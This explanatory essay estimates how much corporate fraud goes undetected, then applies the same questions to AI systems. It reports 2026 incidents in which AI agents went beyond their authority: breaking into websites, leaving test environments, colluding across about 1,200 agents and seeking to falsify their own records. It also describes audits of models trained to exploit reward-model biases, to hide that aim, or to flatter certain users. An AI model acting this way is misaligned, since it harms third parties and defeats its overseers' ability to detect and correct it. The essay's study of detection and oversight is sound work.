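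Restatements account for 168 of the 189 cases behind the preferred estimate, and the researchers say that this measure does not capture fraud. Their finding that one fraud in three comes to light therefore mostly means that other companies corrected their accounts about a third as often as Andersen's former clients did.

The auditors' row leaves out any fraud that an employee or reporter exposed before the auditor could. This probably happened more often at companies with less alert auditors, so part of the gap between 0.6 and 2.0 percent may reflect who found the frauds rather than whether anyone did.

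The researchers estimated from class actions that, in an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39 percent of large companies were allegedly committing a securities fraud that later came to light.

3.39% ÷ 0.332 ≈ 10%

The interval around the 10 percent estimate runs from 7 to 14 percent. The estimate was highest in 2000 and 2001, at nearly 15 percent, and had fallen to 7 percent by 2004. The detection likelihood for class actions, 0.47, would give an average of 7 percent, which is the figure the upper-bound argument directly supports. Reaching 10 percent also requires assuming that securities fraud in general is as well hidden as false accounting.

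The same division for restatements gives an estimate that 41 percent of large companies have accounting violations in an average year, with an interval from 30 to 55 percent. Dyck and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean 41 percent commit severe misreporting, because they could not remove trivial cases, but they still call the misreporting material in their conclusion.

The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper. In a 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that fraud had about a one-in-four chance of being detected and that 15 percent of large companies were committing it. In a 2021 version, after changing their measures of fraud, they put the figures at one third and 11 percent. The "one in seven companies" figure in old articles comes from the draft.

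### Were Andersen's clients different?

Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other large companies between 1998 and 2000, before the scandal, using eight measures. Despite Andersen's reputation, its clients did no worse on any measure to a statistically significant degree, and they did slightly better on the accounting scores. Those scores are more useful here than counts of exposed frauds. If Andersen's auditors were lax, fewer of their clients' frauds would have come to light before 2001, so equal counts could have hidden a difference.

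Andersen's clients looked somewhat worse only on restatements, at 16.4 percent against 13.7 percent over the three years. The gap could be due to chance. If it was real, and Andersen's clients were 1.2 times as likely to have false accounts, the detection likelihood for restatements would rise from 0.34 to about 0.40, still well inside the interval.

The two groups also had different mixes of industries. About a fifth of Andersen's clients were utilities, twice the share among other companies, and relatively few were banks or computer companies. The researchers recalculated the ratios leaving out one industry at a time and describe the results as substantially unchanged. The ratio for restatements did stay between 0.31 and 0.37, but the ratio for frauds exposed by auditors doubled from 0.29 to 0.59 without communications and transport companies. Andersen's clients had only seven such frauds,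 so a few cases in one industry can change the ratio that much.

A further check compared the same companies between 2004 and 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. Former Andersen clients and other companies then had similar rates of restatements and SEC releases. If Andersen's clients had always been more prone to fraud, the gap should have persisted. If the scrutiny had only sped up discoveries that would have happened anyway, former Andersen clients should have had fewer in this later period. Class actions were less common at other companies, at 0.63 times the rate for former Andersen clients, but this comparison rests on only about ten cases at former Andersen clients.

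None of these tests accounts for overzealous auditors. A new auditor who wants to blame any trouble on Andersen may call a defensible judgement an error and insist on a restatement. That would add cases at Andersen's former clients that involved no hidden misconduct and make detection elsewhere look worse than it was. Other biases work in the opposite direction. All auditors became more careful after Enron, and about a quarter of Andersen's clients followed their old audit partner to a new firm, where he had less reason to reveal what he had missed. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which is larger.

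### Allegations from twenty years ago

The 10 percent refers to alleged fraud, because the companies settled without a final verdict. More than a third of the class actions in the researchers' 2010 study involved a company that had failed to disclose another violation of the law, as Sotheby's had. The figure would probably be lower if it counted only deliberate lies in the accounts. The researchers estimate 8 percent for misconduct severe enough to appear in an SEC release, and 2.5 percent for the kind of fraud that auditors expose.

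The data also end early in 2005, and Dyck and colleagues say they can't tell whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act reduced fraud. *Everlasting Fraud* (2024) offers a theoretical model in which regulation reduces fraud without eliminating it, but the current rate can't be estimated from such a model. Nobody has been able to repeat the Andersen comparison, because no other large American audit firm has collapsed since. It is reasonable to believe that much fraud still goes undetected, but there is no direct evidence that one company in ten commits securities fraud today.

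### What the hidden frauds cost

Dyck and colleagues turned their 10 percent into money using other researchers' estimates. When a fraud comes to light, the company loses about 25 percent of its share value, mostly because customers, suppliers and investors no longer trust it. For undetected frauds they used 10.9 percent, the amount by which shares in companies with suspicious accounting scores underperform other shares in a year. Weighted by the share of frauds that come to light, the average cost is

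0.33 × 25% + 0.67 × 10.9% ≈ 16%

of the company's value. If 10 percent of companies are committing fraud, the annual cost is 1.6 percent of the value of all shares. That came to $254 billion in 2004 and $830 billion in 2021. The later figure is larger only because the stock market had grown, since the researchers applied the same 1.6 percent to both years.

The figure for undetected frauds is the less reliable of the two. Most companies with suspicious scores are honest, so their poor returns may have come from investors overpaying for their shares rather than from hidden fraud. The Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss for about 20 years, and the bad acquisitions it made to disguise the loss cost another $300 million. Undetected fraud can therefore be expensive, but one case isn't enough to estimate the average cost.

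The calculation also counts the 25 percent loss once for every year that a fraud lasts, although a company suffers it only once. In their 2014 draft, the researchers corrected for this by dividing by the average length of a fraud, 1.67 years. Applying the same correction to the published figures would reduce the cost from 1.6 to about 1.2 percent, or roughly $650 billion in 2021. However, the estimate leaves out losses to lenders, employees and honest competitors.

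The researchers put the cost of complying with Sarbanes-Oxley at $19.9 billion a year and calculate that reducing the share of fraudulent companies from 10 to 9 percent would save $25 billion. With the correction, the saving would be just under $20 billion, so the act would only break even.

### Other estimates

Researchers have also tried to infer hidden fraud from the pattern of known cases. Wang (2013), in *Corporate Securities Fraud*, modelled committing a fraud and getting caught as two linked events. We see only the cases where both happened. If 3 percent of companies get caught, that could mean 3 percent cheat and all get caught, or 30 percent cheat and a tenth of them get caught. To tell these apart, a model needs a factor that affects one event but not the other. For example, a slump in an industry this year may make investors read its companies' accounts more closely, but it can't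 have made managers cheat two years ago.

The answer then depends on choosing the right factors and equations. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct*, argue that the data alone establish little more than that at least as many companies cheat as get caught. They prefer to state their beliefs about detection openly and show how the result changes with them. When they tested both methods on simulated data that matched Wang's assumptions, Wang's method was much more accurate than theirs, but researchers can't check whether those assumptions are true of real companies. Dyck and colleagues report that a model like Wang's gave an estimate of 10 to 15 percent for fraud at newly listed companies, and that Hahn and colleagues' method gave 15 percent for misconduct of the kind the SEC investigates.

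Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, modelled a chief executive who can raise the share price by breaking accounting rules but may be caught, and fitted the model to companies' actual restatements. In her estimate, a chief executive who misstates earnings has about a 14 percent chance of being caught over five years, and loses 8.5 percent of his retirement wealth if caught. The expected loss is therefore little more than 1 percent, so it is not surprising that 60 percent of chief executives in her model misstate earnings at least once. Most of the misstatements are small, however, and they raise the share price by an average of 2 percent.

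Estimates of this kind are sensitive to the details of the model. Zakolyukina's 2014 draft put the probability of detection at 6 percent, according to an entry in Chicago Booth's *Faculty & Research*. Dyck and colleagues still quote that figure, apparently from a draft. *Fraud Power Laws*, a study of the size of misstatements, cites her as finding that between 10 and 22 percent of companies misreport each year. According to her published abstract, between 2 and 22 percent of chief executives begin misreporting.

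Dyck and colleagues also cite a 2013 survey in which 169 finance chiefs at listed companies guessed, on average, that 18 percent of companies misrepresent their performance. This is weak support for an estimate of fraud, because the survey covered misleading choices that the accounting rules allow, and the finance chiefs were giving their impressions of other companies. Another estimate, that 18 percent of companies manipulated their accounts each year between 1997 and 2005, is also weak because it comes from an accounting score that raises many false alarms.

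These figures are more compatible than they look, because 60 percent of chief executives could shade their earnings slightly at some point while, in any one year, 10 percent of large companies commit something that investors would sue over. All the methods indicate that known cases are a minority, though none could observe hidden fraud directly.

### Misconduct that companies find and keep private

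Companies know of some misconduct that outsiders count as undetected. *The frequency of corporate misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) draws on the confidential records of three large multinational companies that had no recent criminal or serious civil penalties. In 2017 the companies confirmed an average of 128 cases each, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*. Of these, 18 involved bribery and 16 involved false accounting or financial reporting. The broadest public database listed an average of two violations per company that year.

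Three companies that agreed to share their records may not be typical. Soltes therefore made a second estimate using figures from NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for thousands of companies. They received 1.4 reports per 100 employees, which would mean 1,344 reports a year at a company with 96,000 staff, the average size of his three. About 18.5 percent of reports alleged corporate misconduct, and companies confirmed half of all the reports they received:

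1,344 × 18.5% × 50% ≈ 124

The agreement with 128 is impressive, though companies decided for themselves what counted as confirmed in both sources.

We can't compare these numbers with the one in three from the Andersen study. Soltes counts a salesman's bribe to one customer as a case, but it would hardly move the share price of a company with 96,000 employees. His figures are still useful because they separate two meanings of "undetected". Nobody may know of the misconduct except those who took part, or the company may have dealt with it without disclosing it. In the second case an employee's report may have worked, but the published studies of who exposes fraud don't include such reports.

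### What the hidden cases do to the ranking

In the 2010 study by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed 26 of 216 frauds, or 12 percent. If only a third of frauds come to light, employees exposed about 4 percent of all frauds at large companies. By the same estimate, short sellers and journalists exposed about 3 percent each, and auditors between 2 and 3 percent. Even if employees exposed twice as many frauds, more than 60 percent would remain hidden.

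The ranking of who exposes the most fraud could change if hidden frauds differ in kind from known ones. Suppose that 300 companies commit fraud. Half of them leave signs in their published accounts, and short sellers find 60 of these. The other half leave no such signs, and employees find 40. A researcher who counts the 100 known cases will rank short sellers first, with 60 percent. But 110 of the 200 hidden frauds left no signs in the accounts, so a policy that encouraged short selling would miss more than half of them.

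Nobody knows what kinds of fraud go undetected, though there are some clues. Small companies probably have more hidden fraud. When the Andersen comparison was limited to companies with less than $750 million in assets, the detection likelihood for class actions fell from 0.47 to 0.29, largely because lawyers seldom sue companies that can't pay much. The 2014 draft also estimated the detection likelihood a second way. It identified six circumstances that make discovery easier, such as having many analysts following a company, and compared companies that had all six with ordinary ones. The result was close to the one from Andersen's clients. This suggests that much fraud stays hidden because few people had the opportunity or a reason to look, rather than because managers concealed it skilfully.

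The hidden two-thirds of frauds probably involve less than two-thirds of the money, and perhaps much less, because large frauds are harder to sustain. Madoff's fraud collapsed when his clients wanted their money back. *Fraud Power Laws* found that the largest fifth of known misstatements accounted for 92 percent of the total amount misstated. In the study's model, a manager who gets away with a small fraud learns that his monitor is ineffective and takes more the next time. More frequent checks by an incompetent monitor can even increase fraud, because the manager finds out sooner that he has little to fear. Madoff, whose fraud survived several SEC inquiries, fits this pattern.

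Incentives also affect where each group ranks among those who expose fraud. Auditors had much the same access and training at all companies, but they exposed fraud about three times as often at companies that Andersen had audited as at other companies.

A ranking of who detects fraud also leaves out people who have not yet found a way to detect it. Before Erik Lie published his statistical test in 2005, companies that backdated stock options ran little risk of discovery. Researchers later estimated that between 1996 and 2005, 12 percent of listed companies granted options to chief executives or directors on the day of the month when the share price was lowest. The 2010 study covered most of those years, but professors are not among its ten types of detector.

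## Flaws in AI systems: what insiders, journalists, investors, regulators and accidents can reveal

Researchers can estimate how much corporate fraud stays hidden, but they have much less evidence about flaws in AI systems, because the record of discovered cases is short and mostly dates from 2026. Most cases involve AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks on their own, such as searching websites or looking for weaknesses in software. In the cases below, agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, usually during training or testing by the developers or their contractors.

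| Case | Who noticed first | How the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| German programming wiki, from May (OpenAI) | The wiki's moderator, on 2 June, as spam | Outside researchers, through Reuters, on 4 September | Three months |
| Australian government websites, including a Medicare statistics portal, June (OpenAI) | OpenAI, in August | OpenAI told the government in September and apologised | About three months |
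| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, on 16 July | Three days, and four more until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents |
| Three organisations, from April (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Anthropic, on 30 July | Up to four months |
| Hacking incident in a security test (Google) | Unclear | The *Wall Street Journal*, after which Google confirmed it | Unclear |
| US government websites, summer (OpenAI) | Apparently OpenAI | OpenAI, in late September | Weeks or months |
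| GPT-6.1 Astra, an unreleased model (OpenAI) | OpenAI, in internal tests | The *Wall Street Journal*, on 28 September | Unclear, but before release |
| Several Indian organisations (several developers) | The developers | India's cybersecurity agency, on 15 October | Unclear |
| Epoch AI, a research organisation, 20 October (reportedly Google's model) | Epoch, during the attack | Epoch's incident report | One day until the testers told Epoch what had happened |

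This sample is small and not random, since it contains only cases that somebody chose to reveal. OpenAI's agents account for at least five of the nine. Some cases may share a cause. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents in tests overseen by the same Israeli security company, Irregular. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said his staff had set up the tests wrongly and fixed the problem the same day.

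The table leaves out attacks that criminals may have directed. In December 2026 the search company Perplexity blocked an AI agent that was looking for the company's cloud passwords, and related attacks succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). An agent that steals passwords for a thief is doing what its user wants, so the case is weak evidence of a hidden flaw in the model.

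In five of the nine cases the developer seems to have noticed first, and in three the target did. The targets that noticed had seen a lot of activity. Epoch's decoy received 36,411 requests in three hours, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, and agents made about 13,000 edits to the German wiki in one week. By contrast, Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that none of the Indian organisations detected agents reading their business records and personal data. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* reports that the three organisations Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed either.

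### Records that nobody has read

An AI agent usually leaves a transcript, a log of the text it produced and the actions it took. Evidence of a flaw may therefore be on the developer's computers before anyone there knows of the problem, much as the clearing house held records of Madoff's real shareholdings.

Trajectory Labs, the firm that ran the tests on Epoch's site, learned what its agents had done by reading their transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. OpenAI was slower before the Hugging Face attack. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that in the preceding weeks the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

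The German wiki case shows how a failure can go from unknown to concealed. The agents began posting there on 24 May, and the moderator started deleting their pages on 2 June, according to Willison's timeline. Activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down. The researchers who later found the posts believe that OpenAI had learned of them about a day earlier, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but he is quoting the researchers. If they are right, OpenAI did not know about the conduct for about four weeks, then kept it from the public for about eleven.

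### What insiders can report

Managers need employees to help them carry out a fraud, and those employees can expose it. A flaw in an AI model arises during training, when a computer adjusts billions of numbers, and no engineer writes the code that causes it. So the developer may have no employee who knows about the flaw and could leak it.

Insiders can leak what the company has learned. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter for Reuters, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some investigators had wanted to look into a wider pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged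 an investigation and said it had disclosed relevant incidents. Outside researchers had already found the posts, but the insiders added the allegation that OpenAI had known and said nothing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, spoke under his own name. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, he risked losing nearly $2 million of his shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. He disclosed the terms on which staff left and the risks he feared, but did not expose a particular flaw in a model.

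The letter's signatories also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and no law yet prohibited the dangers they feared. Calder's billing clerk, by contrast, can point to a crime. Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says that the firing was unrelated to her objection and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

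### Whistleblower law for AI companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written for this problem. It requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and it bars companies from punishing certain employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed which employees are protected. The table compares the law with the European rules and the main federal bill.

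| Law | Whom it protects | What the report must concern | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | A breach of the AI Act | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
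| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a specific danger | Pending in Congress |

Suppose an engineer who maintains an AI company's servers in San Francisco notices that its agents are posting on a stranger's website. Safety isn't her job, so SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers doesn't cover her. A colleague on the safety team would be covered only if he had reason to believe there was a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Messages on a hobbyists' wiki fall far short of that. He could argue that agents hiding from their developer might one day cause such a disaster, but he would risk losing his job if a court disagreed. An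 older California law protects employees who report illegal conduct, and it might help either of them if the agents had broken into a computer.

An engineer in Dublin is better placed. She can report to her employer or go straight to the authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office takes anonymous reports online. If the authorities don't act in time, the directive may also protect her when she goes to the press. If the company dismisses her, it has to show that it did so for a reason other than her report. However, her report has to concern a breach of the AI Act, and these rules would probably do little to protect a colleague on a Californian contract.

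Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it is still pending, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would come closest to what the letter's signatories wanted because it covers a company's failure to respond properly to a danger, even if the danger itself is legal.

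None of the three offers a reward, though rewards seemed to bring employees forward in health care. Anthropic's staff gained another route when the company listed its shares in November 2026, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act now protects them. If Anthropic falsely told investors that it had fixed a dangerous flaw, an employee could report that to the SEC and apply for an award. But the flaw would have to matter to investors, and many flaws that are dangerous to the public may not.

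### Reporters and volunteer searchers

Reporters depend on someone who has seen the flaw or its effects. At Theranos, those people were laboratory staff and patients. For the German wiki, they were researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader. They found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Anyone could read the wiki's more than 15,000 edits. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and server logs showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees afterwards.

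Once the report appeared, other people knew what to look for. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had set his own AI agent to search for the odd names and repeated phrases in the posts. He belongs to a volunteer group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that agents made nearly 30 edits to one of them, a high-school chemistry wiki, between May and July.

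The volunteers' search resembles Erik Lie's search for backdated options, in that public data revealed a pattern once somebody knew what to look for. Showing who was responsible is harder for the volunteers, because most of the new websites can't yet be tied to any developer, whereas an option grant carries a company's name. Much of the activity also lacks independent confirmation. OpenAI has acknowledged only the German wiki and has promised a framework for disclosing similar events. The search also depends on agents writing where the public can read, so it would have found nothing in India, where the agents read private records.

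The *Wall Street Journal* reported on a flaw in GPT-6.1 Astra that outsiders could not have found, because no user had used the model. OpenAI's internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority, and the company shelved a release planned for October. The public learned the reason for the delay from the newspaper. An unexplained delay would hardly have looked suspicious, because AI companies often change release dates.

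### Betting against an AI company

Short sellers could not bet against Theranos because it was private, and until recently the same was true of the leading specialist AI developers. OpenAI was still private in autumn 2026, but Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Google and Meta have been listed for years, though a flaw in one of their models would affect only part of a much larger business.

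Dan Niles, an American investor, tried to short Anthropic's shares after they jumped on the first day and again the next morning, but found none to borrow either time, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's 20X Sales Valuation Makes Samsung And Hynix Look Like Bargains*. He thought the shares were too expensive and made no claim about the safety of the models. Shares were probably hard to borrow partly because few were in circulation. The company sold about 980 million, roughly 7 percent of the total, and most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

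Shares have since become easier to bet against, judging by *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*. Several fund managers also launched funds that rise when Anthropic's shares fall, which Asianet Newsable's *A New Wave Of Anthropic ETFs Is Coming* lists. Some aim for twice the opposite of each day's movement, which makes them a poor tool for someone expecting a flaw to surface in a year or two. If the shares fall from $100 to $90 one day and return to $100 the next, such a fund gains 20 percent and then loses 22.2 percent:

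1.20 × 0.778 = 0.933

The investor has lost almost 7 percent although the share price hasn't changed.

The bigger obstacle is that a flaw must cost the company a great deal of money before the shares fall far enough to pay for the search. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* mentions. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. If a similar order stopped all of its business for three weeks, it would lose about $3.9 billion in sales. At the offer price investors valued the company at about $1.1 trillion:

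$3.9 billion ÷ $1,100 billion ≈ 0.35%

That is 29 cents on an $83 share. The shares fell by almost 9 percent on their second day of trading without any such event, so a short seller who was right about the flaw could easily lose money on ordinary price movements. A permanent ban or a permanent loss of customers would lower the price more, because it depends mostly on profits that investors expect years from now.

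Anthropic's share price at its listing was no warning of a flaw in its models, and it suggests that buyers were not very worried. The company had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations, and in November investors paid more than the $70 to $78 a share it had first proposed. They may have admired the disclosure, or thought the breaches trivial compared with the company's revenue.

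Accounting scores would not help much either, because a model that misbehaves once in a million conversations doesn't change a company's receivables. A short seller could still test the model or interview customers who had stopped using it. Short sellers who published such work would add something new, since none seems to have exposed any of the nine cases.

### What regulators can demand

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to fix or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. The Commission now has roughly the access that the SEC had to Madoff's brokerage and, like the SEC, needs to know what to ask for.

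The EU is investigating the wiki and Hugging Face cases, according to *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry in an incident database kept by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The entry is machine-written, so it is weak evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who campaigns for AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI had answered the EU while stonewalling Congress, and whether this proved the need for mandatory reporting. His questions are not evidence that OpenAI did so.

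Cert-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, said that AI developers had voluntarily told it about their agents' intrusions. It named neither the developers nor the organisations affected. Its own searches found attacks on Indian companies by criminals using AI agents, so it could detect some intrusions without help, but apparently not the ones the developers reported.

Data-protection law has the same weakness. An organisation in the EU must report a breach of personal data to the authorities within 72 hours of learning about it, so the deadline never starts if the organisation never notices the breach. Spain's data protection agency is investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent allegedly reached personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). Requiring the developer to report would work better for agents like those in India,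 since the developer has the transcripts.

SB 53 does impose such a duty. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly, and most categories require somebody to be hurt. One category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company can reasonably disagree with its critics about whether a swarm of agents on a wiki qualifies.

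Congress has yet to pass an AI law. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the industry, Reuters reported. It can demand documents, but it usually looks for companies that deceived their customers, and a developer that never promised anything about its agents' conduct may not have deceived anyone. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers, but only from 2028.

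Anthropic's draft federal bill would require developers to protect whistleblowers and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Registered outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The government could ask a judge to halt a model only over a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic would be helping to write the rules that bind it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but considers it weaker than a rival House bill.

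The threshold for reporting matters more for discovering flaws than the threshold for stopping a model. None of the nine cases caused close to $1 billion of damage. A regulator that hears only about near-catastrophes would be in the same position as NHTSA before the Firestone recall, when the insurer and the manufacturer, not the regulator, had the claims that might have shown a pattern.

### Accidents and the people who investigate them

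An accident can reveal a flaw that no employee knew of, but only after someone has been harmed. In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide, and his parents found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They sued OpenAI that August. The same day, the company wrote that it had learned over time that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It denies responsibility for his death. As with the General Motors switch, a bereaved family drew attention to a weakness that the manufacturer already knew something about.

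His parents could read the conversations, but harm from an AI system is often harder to trace. If a patient dies after a model gives a doctor slightly wrong advice, or a program fails because a model wrote a subtle error into it, the result looks like a human mistake. Each hospital sees one case, as with Calder's pump, and no insurer yet collects claims about AI models nationwide the way State Farm did for cars.

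The attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, was a well-documented accident that injured no one. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated it at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand the program that scored their test.

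The investigators had six days on the premises over three visits. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own systems, and how the company had handled its inquiry. But it invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they complained of gaps.

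These terms are closer to those of Anton Valukas, whom General Motors hired, than to those of the Grenfell inquiry, which could compel witnesses. Under them, the investigators could reconstruct what the agents did, but could not settle what OpenAI's staff had known beforehand. According to METR, the agents had looked for ways to falsify their own records, so it would help to compare the developer's transcripts with the logs on the victim's computers.

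### Did the flaws come out early?

An optimist can note that the 2026 cases became public quickly. The Hugging Face case took three days, and the slowest case with known dates took about four months, whereas Wirecard's critics waited 12 years. Nobody died in any of the nine cases. Developers found several of the problems themselves, and at least one problem became public before the model was released. Agents that send tens of thousands of requests or messages are easier to catch than a finance director with a forged bank statement. On this view, a class of flaw is coming to light in clumsy early models while the damage is still small.

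The comparison of delays is misleading, though, because the table is missing any case that will take five years to emerge. A case that began in April 2026 and became public before the end of that year can't have taken more than nine months. The average delay for known cases will therefore rise as slower ones become public.

The wiki report began with one website, and the researchers added ten others within about a week, according to Axios. Those sites had carried agents' messages for weeks or months without anyone recognising them. Closer scrutiny also turned up more cases among Arthur Andersen's former clients after Enron. The ten websites show that the number of known cases depended on how hard people were looking. They can't be used to estimate the likelihood of detection, because they may all have belonged to one group of agents and nobody repeated the search on a comparable set of sites.

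Epoch's case complicates both views. Trajectory Labs deliberately gave the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, so their conduct does not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents reached no private data. But this is the only one of the nine cases in which somebody set out to provoke the behaviour, and the testers understood what had happened within a day.

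The 2026 record is therefore good evidence that people notice obvious misconduct by agents, but we can learn little from it about subtler flaws. It includes no case of a model giving subtly bad advice for months, or behaving well because it recognised a test. Such flaws may be rare, or they may leave no sign that a moderator, a reporter or a short seller would recognise.

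## Flaws in AI systems: finding them by testing the model

The agents in the 2026 cases were exposed because they acted where other people could see them. A flaw that appears only in private conversations, or only rarely, will stay hidden unless somebody looks for it. A tester looking for one in an AI model can do things that no fraud investigator can. An investigator who asks Calder's finance manager about the 60 clinics can surprise him only once, because he will remember the question and warn his colleagues. A tester can copy a model and question each copy as if it were the first. She can ask the same question a million times, or return to the middle of a conversation, change one word and see whether the answer changes. If the developer lets her, she can also look inside the model while it answers.

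### Levels of access

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, examine its workings and train it further. The training data are the documents and example conversations the developer used to set the weights. Most outsiders have neither and can use the model only through an interface, sending text to the developer's computers and getting text back.

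How much a tester's access to a model matters depends on the flaw. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained one model to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everybody else normally. A tester with an ordinary interface would see nothing wrong unless she thought to say that she worked at Anthropic. If she controls the raw text that the model receives, she can enter the marker that opens a user's turn and let the model write the user's message. This model wrote messages in which users said they worked for Anthropic, which revealed what triggered the flaw. A tester with the weights can read the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, though no tool that did this helped here. A tester with the training data could search it for the word "Anthropic".

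Developers can also grant access between these levels. They can switch off the safeguards that block dangerous answers, or let testers read the chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an audit in which the organisers knew what was wrong with the model and the testers did not. During training, a program called a reward model scores a model's answers, and its scores can be biased. The researchers wrote fictional documents describing dozens of these biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a model on them. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of the biases. It also began exploiting others that appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward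 model. The researchers then trained it not to reveal this aim.

Four teams then looked for the problem without knowing what it was. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Between them, they searched the training data, tried to provoke strange answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that a person can label. The fourth team had only an interface and failed. It could ask for recipes and notice the chocolate, but it couldn't look up the documents that explained the chocolate.

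Access to the model's weights and training data probably made the difference, but only one team worked without it. That team lacked both, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The audit was also easier than a real one would be, because the training data included documents describing the flaw, and no such documents exist when a flaw arises by accident.

### Planting many flaws and counting

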